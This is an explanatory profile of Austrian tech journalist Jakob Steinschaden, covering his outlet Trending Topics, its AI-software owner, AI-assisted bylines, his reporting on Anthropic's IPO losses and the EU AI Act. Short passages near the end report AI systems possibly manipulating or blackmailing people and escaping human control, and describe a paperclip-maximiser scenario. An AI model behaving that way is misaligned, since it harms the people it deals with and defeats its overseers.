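# Jakob Steinschaden's journalism and commentary on artificial intelligence

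## Steinschaden, Trending Topics and how the articles are made

Jakob Steinschaden is an Austrian technology journalist who wrote a book about Facebook and co-founded Trending Topics with Bastian Kellhofer. Trending Topics is a Vienna-based online news outlet that covers startups and technology in German and English. Much of Steinschaden's recent work is about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, images, sound or code on request) and the companies that build it.

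Two facts make it harder to infer Steinschaden's opinions from that work. Since June 2025, Trending Topics has belonged to newsrooms.ai, an AI writing software company in which he holds equity. Some recent articles also carry the byline "Jakob Steinschaden, co-produced by AI", so readers cannot tell from the page which sentences he wrote.

### Career and books

Reliable details of Steinschaden's earlier newsroom jobs are lacking. The earliest confirmed work is a book, *Phänomen Facebook* ("The Facebook Phenomenon"), published by Carl Ueberreuter. The Berliner, an English-language magazine in Berlin, interviewed Steinschaden about the book when it was new. In its introduction, the magazine wrote that the German consumer protection minister, Ilse Aigner, had announced "last spring" that she was deleting her Facebook account. Aigner did that in 2010, so the interview dates from 2010 or early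 2011.

The book deals with Facebook's economic and social effects. The Berliner's interview with Steinschaden opens with the complaint that Facebook harvests personal data and sells access to it, but this is the interviewer's wording and can't be taken as the book's thesis. The magazine also asked Steinschaden for their "main criticism" of the company, so it at least considered the book critical. The publication details and argument of a second title under Steinschaden's name, *Digitaler Frühling* ("Digital Spring"), are unconfirmed. *Phänomen Facebook* came out some twelve years before ChatGPT and is about a social network's business, so it doesn't show what Steinschaden would later think of language models.

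Trending Topics followed around 2015. The date is inferred from a 2025 article in Silicon Canals, a European technology news site, which reported that newsrooms.ai had bought the outlet and that it had been running for ten years. The article names Steinschaden and Kellhofer as the founders. According to *Bastian Kellhofer*, a short professional profile, Kellhofer had run the relaunch of the business magazine *Cash Flow*, started a content agency called Feuereifer and spent five years as an editor in the News publishing group. At Trending Topics, his main tasks were building the company and raising its revenue.

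Both founders stayed on after the sale. Silicon Canals reported that they would hold equity in newsrooms.ai and contribute to product development, strategy and business development. Tech.eu's *Austrian startup newsrooms raises €750K to transform AI-driven content creation* (2025) reported that by October 2025 the new owner counted them as members of its founding team. Steinschaden is therefore now both a journalist and a part-owner of an AI software company.

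### The outlet and its income

Trending Topics describes itself on the site of ECN, an Austrian partner organisation, as one of the leading innovation portals in the German-speaking world. Its German edition is written for the domestic startup scene, while its English edition, Trending Topics International, is aimed especially at Central and Eastern Europe. The company also produces videos, magazines and a podcast, and runs a second portal, Tech & Nature, on technology and sustainability. Steinschaden's talk show, "Wasner + Steinschaden", is part of the company's audio output.

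The outlet's self-description is undated and evidently older than the AI boom. It lists startups, crypto, sustainability and mobility as subjects, and the profile of Kellhofer has a similar list that includes blockchains. Neither mentions AI. According to Silicon Canals, the company announced a growing focus on AI only when it was sold to an AI company in 2025. It is hard to tell how much the new owner influenced this shift, because technology publications generally moved towards AI in those years and Trending Topics would very likely have done so under any owner.

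Several kinds of business support the journalism. The outlet organises events that bring together startups, established companies and what it calls decision-makers. It also set up a job platform, Trending Topics Jobs, with the recruitment site wecanbeheroes.io and partners including the crypto broker Bitpanda, the venture capital firm Speedinvest and the delivery service Mjam. Startup reporters in Vienna write about companies like these. The ECN text also promises employers, in the language of advertising, that the platform will show the world what makes each company special. None of this shows how much money each line of business brings in.

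Trending Topics also publishes articles that a company or partner has paid for, which it labels "Sponsored". On the front page of 28 October 2026, six of the first 19 stories (32 percent) had that label. The share across a whole year could be quite different, because this count covers a single day and sponsored items may sit higher on the page than ordinary news. The count also doesn't measure how much of the outlet's revenue comes from sponsored articles. Still, it is enough to show that paid texts are a routine part of what the outlet publishes, and that anyone collecting its articles on AI has to check the label before treating one as journalism.

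### The software behind the outlet

In June 2025, newsrooms.ai bought Trending Topics for an undisclosed price. According to Tech.eu's *Newsrooms.ai acquires Austrian tech media platform Trending Topics* (2025), the outlet's media house had incubated newsrooms.ai and spun it off in 2024 with its own team of developers and money from Hermann Futter, chief executive of the Compass Group.

Accounts of the origin differ a little. In its October 2025 article on the company's funding round, Tech.eu reported that the company was founded inside Futter's Compass Group and that ownership later passed to the founding team. The two versions may describe different stages, first the software and then the legal company. FFG's *Newsrooms.AI*, an older public project record from the Austrian research funding agency, suggests that the software began in the newsroom. It covers work from 15 November 2023 to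 14 November 2024 and describes the tool as one that journalists developed for publishers and other content creators.

The final report in that record also describes the software. A user supplies basic information, typically a press release, and a large language model turns it into a finished article in the user's own style, which the software has learned from the user's earlier writing. If the material is a recorded interview, a podcast or a video, the software transcribes it first. It can also summarise, translate, suggest headlines and check how well a text is likely to do in search engines. At that time the company offered models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral as well as Anthropic's Claude, because some handled technical information better and others wrote more creatively.

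One feature, the "Startup Interviewer", lets a young company give its interview to a chatbot. The FFG record lists its launch as a notable success. A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, but it lacks background that a reporter might have, such as who the founder's competitors are or what the founder promised last year. It is unclear whether Trending Topics has published interviews made this way.

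By October 2025, the product no longer required users to write a prompt. They could upload a document or recording and receive a blog article, a press release or a social media post, and the company promised to process all data within the EU. Tech.eu reported new financing of €750,000, with the investor Hansi Hansmann joining Futter. The company's customers included corporate communication departments, agencies and editorial offices. The same software can therefore help a company write a press release and a newsroom turn that release into an article, with very little human writing in either text.

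This ownership gives Steinschaden a financial interest in the subject of the reporting. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were suppliers to newsrooms.ai, and cheaper or better models from any of them would improve its product, so the interest is not simply in those companies doing well. Newsrooms.ai needs publishers and press offices to accept machine-written text. Steinschaden's articles on AI in the media therefore bear more directly on the business than articles on, say, a chip maker's share price.

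### The line "co-produced by AI"

When the sale became public in June 2025, Silicon Canals reported that Trending Topics would become one of the first media brands "co-produced with AI at the core of its operations". The author line uses nearly the same words and probably grew out of that plan. The exact date of its first use is unclear, and may be earlier or later than the sale.

Trending Topics does not appear to have published an explanation of the line. Readers can see that AI was involved and that the article carries Steinschaden's byline, but not which model the outlet used, whether that model drafted the text or only transcribed an interview, or who checked the facts before publication. The outlet probably used its owner's software, but the line does not name it.

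Articles made in very different ways could fairly be published as "co-produced by AI". Steinschaden might conduct an interview, have the software transcribe it and write the article alone. The software might instead turn a company's announcement into a complete draft, which Steinschaden reads and approves. Or he might write every word of an article in German and have a model translate it into English. The newsrooms.ai product can do the transcription, drafting and translation.

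Imitation of style makes it even harder to tell which attitudes in the texts are Steinschaden's. Readers who know a journalist's work can normally recognise the author by a favourite phrase or a habitual note of irony. Software that learns from a user's past articles is built to reproduce these traits, so a sceptical aside in a co-produced article may be Steinschaden's own doubt about a company or a model's imitation of his usual tone. Journalists who publish under their own name take responsibility for the content, including factual errors, but the byline is weaker evidence that they hold every attitude the wording suggests.

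There is still a case for the label, because many newsrooms use language models without disclosing it, while readers of Trending Topics at least know to be careful. Silicon Canals reported that the owner's test clients generated more than 1,000 articles a month before the official launch, but that figure combines media and corporate users and does not show how many articles appeared on Trending Topics.

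### Three levels of attribution

What can be said about Steinschaden's opinions depends on who is speaking in a given passage, and the texts fall into three levels.

An own-voice statement is an opinion Steinschaden gives as their own, in a signed comment, column, book, interview or podcast. It is the only direct evidence of what Steinschaden thinks. The clearest early example on generative AI is from when the outlet was sold. Steinschaden told the press that generative AI was more than a useful extra and called it "the new foundation of digital communication". In the same statement, which Silicon Canals printed, Steinschaden called the merger a "killer combination" and said the two companies were anticipating what many others would inevitably face.

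The opinion is clearly Steinschaden's own, but a founder announcing a deal that gives them equity will not dwell on the product's drawbacks. The statement is good evidence that he expected AI to change publishing thoroughly, since he would be unlikely to sell his own outlet to an AI company if he didn't believe that. It is not evidence about whether the change is good for readers, or about the dangers of AI outside the media business. An unscripted podcast remark, made with no deal to promote, would be stronger evidence.

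A bylined report is a news article under Steinschaden's name that reports events and need not express an opinion. It can show what Steinschaden considered worth covering and which facts came first. Many reports together can show a pattern, for instance if those on one company repeatedly mentioned its losses, but a single report shows much less. Steinschaden's article on Anthropic's stock-market prospectus is evidence that the outlet considered the filing news. If the article mentioned a large loss, that would be primarily a fact about Anthropic and not necessarily a criticism by Steinschaden. Co-produced articles are the same kind of evidence, but their emphasis and adjectives may come from the software.

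A quoted view belongs to the person quoted. For example, when Hansmann joined newsrooms.ai as an investor, he said that one person could in future produce all the content for an entire publishing house. Steinschaden was by then on the company's founding team and may well agree, or may find the idea absurd, but Hansmann's remark isn't evidence of either. The same applies to the founders, executives and politicians Steinschaden quotes in articles. Journalists quote remarks they think are relevant, often because they expect readers to object to them.

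Sponsored articles belong to none of the three levels. The client pays for the message, so even one with a journalist's name on it would be poor evidence of that journalist's opinion.

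## News reports on ChatGPT and the AI companies

Steinschaden's report of 26 October 2026 on Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, is the best evidence of how he covers the AI industry. The headline is about enormous losses, and Steinschaden explains in the text why most of them cost the company no cash. No dated article under his name on OpenAI, Google, Meta or Nvidia is confirmed, so his coverage since 2022 can't be traced year by year.

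### From ChatGPT to the stock market

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An undated Trending Topics article discussed reports that Microsoft would build the chatbot into its search engine, Bing. It probably dates from January 2023 or soon after, since those reports were circulating early that month, when Morris (2023) wrote in *OpenAI is reportedly raising funds at a $29 billion valuation* that ChatGPT could challenge Google Search in this way. It is unclear whether Steinschaden wrote the Trending Topics article.

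The article reflects what seemed important before OpenAI sold a ChatGPT subscription and before Anthropic released Claude to the public. Much of the commercial interest in chatbots at the time was about how they would affect Google.

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, about 33 times the figure reported for OpenAI in January 2023. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that the new valuation put Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. On 1 June Anthropic submitted a confidential draft for a stock market listing, and OpenAI announced its own filing about a week later, according to Stern's *Eine Woche nach Anthropic* (2026).

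Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus leaked in September. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the losses, the growth and the company's warning that AI could end humanity. Journalists who wrote about the public version a month later could have known all three themes in advance.

### The $132 billion headline

Steinschaden's article lists 15 facts from the prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to future shareholders. The headline gives losses of $132 billion since 2023. According to the text, Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion (90 percent) came from revaluing financing instruments.

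These instruments were notes, a form of debt that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion, convertible into shares worth $1 billion at the time, and the share price then triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion. It may have to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing. Once the investor converts the note, the debt leaves the company's books and the other shareholders own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

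A higher valuation can therefore produce a bigger reported loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading of the prospectus, explains the loss of about $80 billion the same way and adds that investors have in effect already converted the notes. This supports Steinschaden's main point, but not the exact figure of $72.4 billion.

The first half of 2026 looks very different depending on the measure:

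| Measure, first half of 2026 | Amount | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion | Steinschaden's article |
| Loss from revaluing financing instruments | −$72.4 billion | Steinschaden's article |
| Net loss without the revaluation | −$8.3 billion | Calculated from the two figures above |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6 billion | Steinschaden's article |
| Cash flow | +$3.9 billion | Mowshowitz |

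According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Someone who read only the headline would probably assume it had spent the $132 billion.

The adjusted operating income can mislead in the other direction. Without the revaluation, Anthropic still lost $8.3 billion, so the adjusted profit of $1.6 billion leaves out almost $10 billion in other costs. Companies often exclude employees' pay in shares from adjusted figures, and operating income is calculated before interest and tax, but it is unclear how the $10 billion divides among such items. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable based on its cash flow, but cash flow also leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders.

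The earlier years show a similar gap. In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, Kanchwala reported an operating loss of just over $8 billion for 2025, compared with the net loss of $42 billion. Nearly $34 billion of that year's loss came from outside the company's operations, probably for the same reason as in 2026. Together with the $72.4 billion, that makes about $106 billion, or 80 percent of the $132 billion in the headline. The losses for 2023 and 2024 totaled only about $9 billion.

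Net losses also distort comparisons between AI companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 results from accounts that reached the press. On revenue of $13.07 billion, the company lost $20.92 billion from its operations and $60.4 billion once all other items were counted. OpenAI's net loss was $4.60 per dollar of revenue and Anthropic's was about $9.10, which makes Anthropic look twice as bad. Their operating losses were close, at $1.60 per dollar of revenue for OpenAI and about $1.75 for Anthropic.

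The headline figure was out of date a week later, when the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *IPO* (2026) a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That implies another $23 billion in losses in the third quarter and a total of about $155 billion since 2023. Revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, seven times the $4.6 billion for all of 2025. A total of past losses does not show that growth, although Mowshowitz noted that it had slowed in the third quarter.

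It also doesn't show the largest financial risk, which is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than its entire revenue. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion, while the headline of Kanchwala's article gives a spending plan of $518 billion. The two figures may cover different contracts or periods. Either would be hard to pay if revenue stopped growing, so the company isn't necessarily safe just because most of its past loss was an accounting effect.

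Anthropic's share sale in November raised $107.3 billion, the most of any stock market listing so far. MOZ's *KI-Firma aus den USA* reported that demand was high enough for the company to offer extra shares. That demand doesn't prove the price was right, but someone who had seen only the $132 billion figure would probably not have expected it.

Steinschaden's headline was accurate, since the losses are real under accounting rules, and the article gave readers the information they needed to interpret them. But many people who see a headline on a front page or in a newsletter never open the article. A headline that gave both the operating result and the net loss would have served them better.

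### Losses, growth or danger to humanity

Other outlets headlined the same prospectus differently. Almazora (2026) balanced the loss with the growth in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*. n-tv's *Anthropic legt Informationen für möglichen Weltrekord-Börsengang offen* (2026) emphasised the possible world-record listing, with "rapid growth, red figures" in a smaller line above.

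Several American outlets led with the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also listed the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as risks. ABC News (2026) gave the length of the risk section in its headline, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

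The length of a risk section can also mislead, because these sections cover ordinary business problems too. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated keeping AI systems under control as a routine problem. He thinks the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business. He also reports that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. For an investor, that plan matters at least as much as the revaluation of some notes.

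It is unconfirmed whether any of Steinschaden's 15 facts covers the safety risks. The headline does not mention them, but this is weak evidence of how seriously he takes them. Trending Topics is for people who found, fund or work in startups, and they have an obvious interest in what an AI company earns and spends. Mowshowitz, who writes for readers interested in AI itself, listed ten points about the prospectus, with existential risk first and the loss eighth. The difference may come from the readership as much as from the writers' opinions.

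Readers can learn even less from the choice of subject, because business outlets in several countries covered the prospectus within a day or so, and a startup news site would have needed a good reason to ignore it. An article on a subject that almost every competitor ignored would be better evidence of Steinschaden's own interests.

The focus on losses wasn't unusual either, since Almazora, Kanchwala and dpa-AFX all put losses in their headlines. It could reflect doubt about the AI boom, the software's wording if AI co-produced the article, or simply the appeal of a very large number to readers. At least it doesn't look like promotion of Anthropic, a supplier to newsrooms.ai.

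This one article covers losses, operating results and how Anthropic finances itself. It can't show how often Steinschaden writes about valuations, computing costs, new products or safety.

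## Podcast talk and startup coverage on Europe's place in AI

Steinschaden has a financial interest in how Europeans see their dependence on American AI. He co-founded eustella, a Vienna startup that has offered an AI assistant as a European alternative to ChatGPT and Claude since June 2026. Steininger (2026) introduced him as the founding team's media and AI specialist in *Ein Wiener Start-up als Alternative zu ChatGPT & Co*.

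His own views on Europe's position are much harder to establish. He discusses AI on a podcast with a co-host, but an episode summary may not show which of them made a particular point. There is no confirmed signed comment in which he explains why European AI companies trail the American labs. The closest is a remark about Austrian business culture, which may not be his.

### The podcast and its hosts

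In "Wasner + Steinschaden", Steinschaden discusses AI with Clemens Wasner, who founded and runs the AI company enliteAI. They previously hosted "AI Talk", a series within the outlet's daily podcast. According to Rephonic's podcast directory page, *Trending Topics Tech Talk*, they ended a year of AI Talk by reviewing its high and low points, apparently at the end of 2025. "Wasner + Steinschaden" reached episode 28 in October 2026, so it is probably the same conversation under a new name. If the episodes came out weekly, the first would date from about April 2026, but the starting date is unconfirmed.

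Wasner lived in Japan and Beijing for a decade, according to the notes to his LTAT Live Sessions interview, *AI expert what 10 years in Asia taught Clemens Wasner*. He can therefore compare Europe with Asia from experience, which many European commentators cannot. After returning to Austria, he helped create the Austrian AI Landscape in 2017, an overview of the country's companies and organisations working on AI. He also represents AI Austria, an association that promotes the technology.

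Both hosts therefore benefit when more companies use AI, and neither seems likely to argue that they should use less of it. Steinschaden also benefits when customers care where their AI comes from, because eustella depends on that. The AI Talk descriptions on Rephonic list each host's organisations, including newsrooms.ai for Steinschaden, so listeners could at least look up the connection. Those descriptions date from before eustella launched, and it is unclear whether the newer series mentions it.

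### Nvidia's opinion of Europe

In the title of episode 28, the hosts attribute the view that Europe is at the level of a developing country to Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. Someone at Nvidia may have made the comparison, or the hosts may have sharpened what Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive at the time, said in Berlin that month.

Huang was blunt about Germany. The headline of Euronews' *NVIDIA-Chef in Berlin* (2026) stated that Germany had been left behind in AI, and that of Rundschau Online's *Nichts schmerzt mich mehr* (2026) quoted him: "nothing pains me more" and "so far behind". Both articles appeared around 19 October, before an investment summit where the organisers expected him as a star guest.

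Two days later, Huang sounded much more hopeful. At Nvidia's technology conference he called Europe a key player in AI, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht Europa als KI-Schlüsselakteur* (2026), and compared the change under way to an industrial revolution. That day he also urged German businesses to focus fully on using AI, n-tv reported in *Nvidia-Chef fordert von deutscher Wirtschaft Fokus auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

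These statements are compatible, since Germany can be behind today while Europe as a whole has good prospects. But none of the headlines contains the comparison with a developing country, and the harsh judgement is about Germany, not the whole continent. If the hosts had Huang's remarks in mind, the title left out the hopeful part. If they recorded the episode before 19 October, they must have been talking about something else.

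Huang may have meant every word, but he is also not a neutral observer of Europe, because Nvidia sells chips. A government may buy them because it believes its country is far behind and wants to catch up, or because it believes its country can become a key player.

As with any quoted view, the title is no evidence that Steinschaden agrees with the comparison.

### Founders, culture and money

The clearest confirmed discussion of European AI companies is in an older episode, Trending Topics' *AI Talk 41*. The show notes describe Steinschaden as audibly "geflasht" (blown away), having just returned from TechBBQ, a startup conference in Copenhagen. He had met four such companies there: Lovable, a Swedish company whose product writes software from users' descriptions; Synthesia in London, which makes videos with artificial presenters; ElevenLabs, which generates speech; and Silo AI, a Finnish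 developer.

The notes call them European champions and contrast Scandinavia's strong entrepreneurial culture with an Austrian "Intermediär-Mentalität", roughly a middleman mentality. The notes don't define the term, but it probably refers to people who would rather advise, broker or administer than build a company. The notes also don't name the speaker. It was more likely Steinschaden, since he had just come back from Copenhagen, but Wasner knows the Austrian AI business at least as well.

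The unidentified speaker was comparing two parts of Europe. The remark could help explain why Lovable comes from Sweden and not Austria, but not why Europe trails the United States. If anything, Scandinavian success is a reason not to treat Europe as a single case with a single weakness.

The four companies are also limited evidence of European strength. Lovable, Synthesia and ElevenLabs each became known for a particular kind of product, and their success doesn't show that a European company can match OpenAI or Anthropic in general-purpose models. The fourth, Silo AI, already had an American owner, the chip company AMD, which bought it in 2024.

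The available figures don't suggest that Austria simply has too few founders. The 2025 edition of the AI Landscape contained more than 300 entries. A shared office for AI companies that opened in Vienna in February 2026 had about 85 startups by September, according to APA-OTS's *Vier Monate nach dem Launch im AI:AT Coworking Hub* (2026), a press release from the publicly funded AI Factory Austria. These counts don't measure how large or ambitious the companies are. The Landscape also includes organisations other than companies, so some of its entries could be the middlemen the podcast complained about.

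Money is at least as good an explanation as culture, although Steinschaden is not confirmed to have cited it. Anthropic spent an average of about $20 million a day on computing and infrastructure in 2025. The €750,000 that newsrooms.ai raised that October would have covered roughly one hour of that spending. Newsrooms.ai never set out to build a model like Claude, but even a very determined founder could not have built one with that budget. Culture may still matter indirectly, if European funding rounds are small because investors are cautious.

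Peter Steinberger's career also fits the money explanation better. He grew up in Upper Austria, built a document software company, sold it to a New York investor in 2021 and later created OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent that can program, make phone calls and book restaurants. Langer (2026) reports in *Peter Steinberger*, an interview for the Austrian magazine trend, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all approached him. Steinberger said he received no job offers from Europe, and he joined OpenAI at the start of 2026.

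Steinberger himself criticises Austrians for looking at problems before opportunities, a complaint similar to the one in AI Talk 41. But he had plenty of entrepreneurial drive and still left. By his own account, he lacked an employer in Europe that wanted him, and few there could have matched OpenAI's resources. According to Langer's interview, Steinberger used about $10 million of AI computation in September 2026 alone, more than ten times the funding round of newsrooms.ai. OpenAI's real costs may have been lower if he used customer prices for his figure.

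There is no confirmed article by Steinschaden about Steinberger. But there is a business connection through eustella, whose chief executive, Matteo Rosoli, told Steininger that OpenClaw had "strongly inspired" the product.

### Eustella and European independence

The changes Steinschaden would make to Europe's position are also unconfirmed, but he has worked on one possible answer as a founder of the app eustella. Users can ask it questions, research subjects, make images and presentations, and build AI agents. Basic use is free, and subscriptions start at about six euros a month.

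Its founders use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rather than building a large language model from scratch. They run these models on servers of the German cloud company Ionos. In June 2026, according to Steininger, they included models from Google, OpenAI, the Chinese company Alibaba and the French company Mistral. Rosoli promised that all processing would stay in the EU and that the company would never use customers' data to train models.

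Dax (2026), in *Wiener Start-up macht ChatGPT mit KI-App Konkurrenz*, reported that Anthropic had to block users outside the United States from its best models that month on the orders of the American government. This strengthened the case for such a product, because a European company that rents access to Claude can lose it overnight, while one that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever a foreign government or developer later decides.

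That independence applies to the present model but not necessarily to the next one. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, eustella could continue with the last version it had, which would fall further behind every month. The company would then need another open model or enough money to train its own. In June, Rosoli told Dax that eustella was a "first step towards sovereignty" and that Europe did not yet have such large, capable models of its own.

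By October he was more confident. Version 1.5, released on the 20th, is based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team in Vienna post-trained it (trained it further) on its own data, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. In the announcement carried by APA-OTS, Rosoli said that a European team had shown it could move close to the world's best.

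The results in the announcement don't support that much. Eustella tested its version against the original Qwen model on 14 common benchmarks and found an improvement on all of them, by five points on average. The largest gains were in programming, following complex instructions and long conversations. This is good evidence that the extra training worked, though eustella did the measuring itself. But the comparison was only with the original model, so it doesn't show whether eustella's version is close to the best models in the world or far behind them.

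The number of users also remains modest. Rosoli told Dax in June that he wanted at least half a million by the end of the year, but four months later eustella had just over 22,000, about 4 percent of his target. This is still respectable growth for a small company, since the test phase had attracted 5,000.

All of these claims are Rosoli's or the company's. Steinschaden presumably believes that Europeans want an alternative to American AI, since he helped found a company to sell one, but that doesn't mean he shares his chief executive's opinion of how good the product is.

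### A sponsored article from the same owner

On 28 October 2026, eight days after the release of version 1.5, the front page of Trending Topics carried a sponsored article praising eustella's open-weight AI. Dax reported in June that AI Newsrooms Technology, the company behind newsrooms.ai and Trending Topics, was also behind eustella. Kellhofer and Steinschaden are founders of both eustella and Trending Topics.

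Eustella's legal ownership may have changed by October. Steininger wrote in June that AI Newsrooms was funding eustella from its own cash flow but would probably soon make it independent. Even if it had, two of the people behind eustella would still be the founders of the site advertising it.

The "Sponsored" label therefore correctly marked the article as promotional, but it would have led most readers to think an outside customer had bought the space, when the publisher was promoting a product of its own group or founders. Whether any money changed hands is unknown. One sentence disclosing the shared founders and owner would have prevented this misunderstanding, but it is unclear whether the article contained one.

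Independent coverage of the same release included details missing from the promotional text. News.at's *Eustella* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA, stated near the beginning that the company had built its system on freely available Chinese models. The announcement in APA-OTS named Qwen but not its country of origin. The announcement gave gender and ethnic or national origin as examples of bias, while News.at mentioned political and ideological bias, a more obvious concern with a model trained in China.

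The front page of 28 October also had a news item about a new index that had marked down open-weight models. That was awkward for a company whose product depends on such models, and an owner who wanted to suppress bad news about them would have had a reason to drop the item. Neither this one item nor the sponsored article can prove whether the owners influence the newsroom's reporting, however. A fair test would compare several months of articles on eustella with those on its rivals and check whether unfavourable results received the same attention.

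Eustella, a product Steinschaden helped to found, has competed with Claude since June 2026, and the headline of his article on Anthropic's losses could benefit Eustella. Outlets without a competing product ran similar headlines, which is a reason not to suspect a commercial motive. But readers of his articles on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should know that he now competes with all three.

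## Statements on AI risk and the EU AI Act

Steinschaden's views on the dangers of AI and on the EU AI Act are unknown. There is no confirmed column, interview, podcast remark or other comment by him on either subject.

The closest Steinschaden comes to a statement on AI risk or the EU AI Act is his 2025 statement on the sale of Trending Topics, which presented AI in publishing as an opportunity.

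The Act still affects him directly because it has rules for chatbots and for news written with AI, and companies he helped found offer a chatbot and software for writing news with AI.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

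People could easily agree with either the letter calling for a pause or the sentence about extinction without agreeing with both. The letter also raised propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a supporter of the pause did not have to believe that AI might cause human extinction. The sentence about extinction did not include a call to stop AI development, and the lab heads who signed it went on building larger models.

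In *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“*, an overview for the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, Stefan Hügel explains part of the case for a moratorium. He writes that many scientists fear that an AI that improves itself ever faster could displace humans in the long run, and that developers could pass tipping points without noticing. If that is right, waiting for clear evidence of danger means waiting too long. But the same argument would have justified a pause in almost any year, because no observation could show that the tipping point was still far away.

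No article by Steinschaden on either text is confirmed. Even an article endorsing the open letter would not establish his view of existential risk, since he might have supported the letter out of concern about disinformation or jobs.

### Resignations and warnings in autumn 2026

AI risk returned to the news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Threaten Humanity By Decade's End* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

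In October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 texts, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it, he urged safety-minded employees to leave the labs he had asked to pause three years earlier.

German-language outlets handled the warnings in different ways. Euronews' *„Spiel mit unserem Leben“: Ex-Anthropic-Forscher warnt vor KI-Katastrophe* (2026) put "a gamble with our lives" in quotation marks and attributed the warning to the former researcher, which is the usual way to relay a claim without endorsing it. A week later, Stoppel (2026) used a thought experiment in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* to explain how a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. The line above the headline, "fate as a paper clip", alludes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips.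 It turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people, without any hostility towards them. Such an article can make a warning easier to take seriously even if its author doubts it.

At the end of the month, RTL's *Anthropic warnt* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own prospectus listed manipulation, blackmail and loss of control among its risks. Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk they can think of, since shareholders may sue over one they left out. An employee who resigns has no such reason and usually gives up a good salary, so a resignation is better evidence of sincere belief, though it isn't evidence that the belief is correct.

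No article by Steinschaden on the resignations is confirmed, so there is nothing to classify as endorsing, doubting or relaying them.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties according to what an AI system is used for, with separate rules for the large models these systems are built on. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024.

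The EU AI Act has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025. They include social scoring and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the 2023 deal. The deal also limited how the police may use biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

High-risk uses are legal but come with many duties. These uses include software that sorts job applications, assesses borrowers or marks exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure a person can oversee it.

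Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had to document the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These extra duties are the part of the law closest to existential risk, because the EU's code of practice for these developers lists loss of control among the dangers.

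The 2023 deal set maximum fines ranging from €7.5 million or 1.5 percent of worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7 percent, and the final text lowered the 1.5 percent to 1 percent. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small companies and startups, so a startup with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000 for using a banned system.

### Rules for AI-written news and for chatbots

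Article 50 of the Act covers texts like those on Trending Topics. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The exception is broad enough that an editor who reads and approves a machine-written draft may not have to tell readers anything. If Steinschaden or a colleague reviews the articles that carry the line "co-produced by AI", the outlet is probably disclosing more than the law requires. If nobody reviews them, the line would probably satisfy the duty, although "co-produced" would understate the role of software that wrote the text alone.

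Newsrooms.ai sells the software, so it has a separate duty as a provider to mark the generated text in a form that other machines can detect. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, but turning a press release into a finished article seems to go well beyond that.

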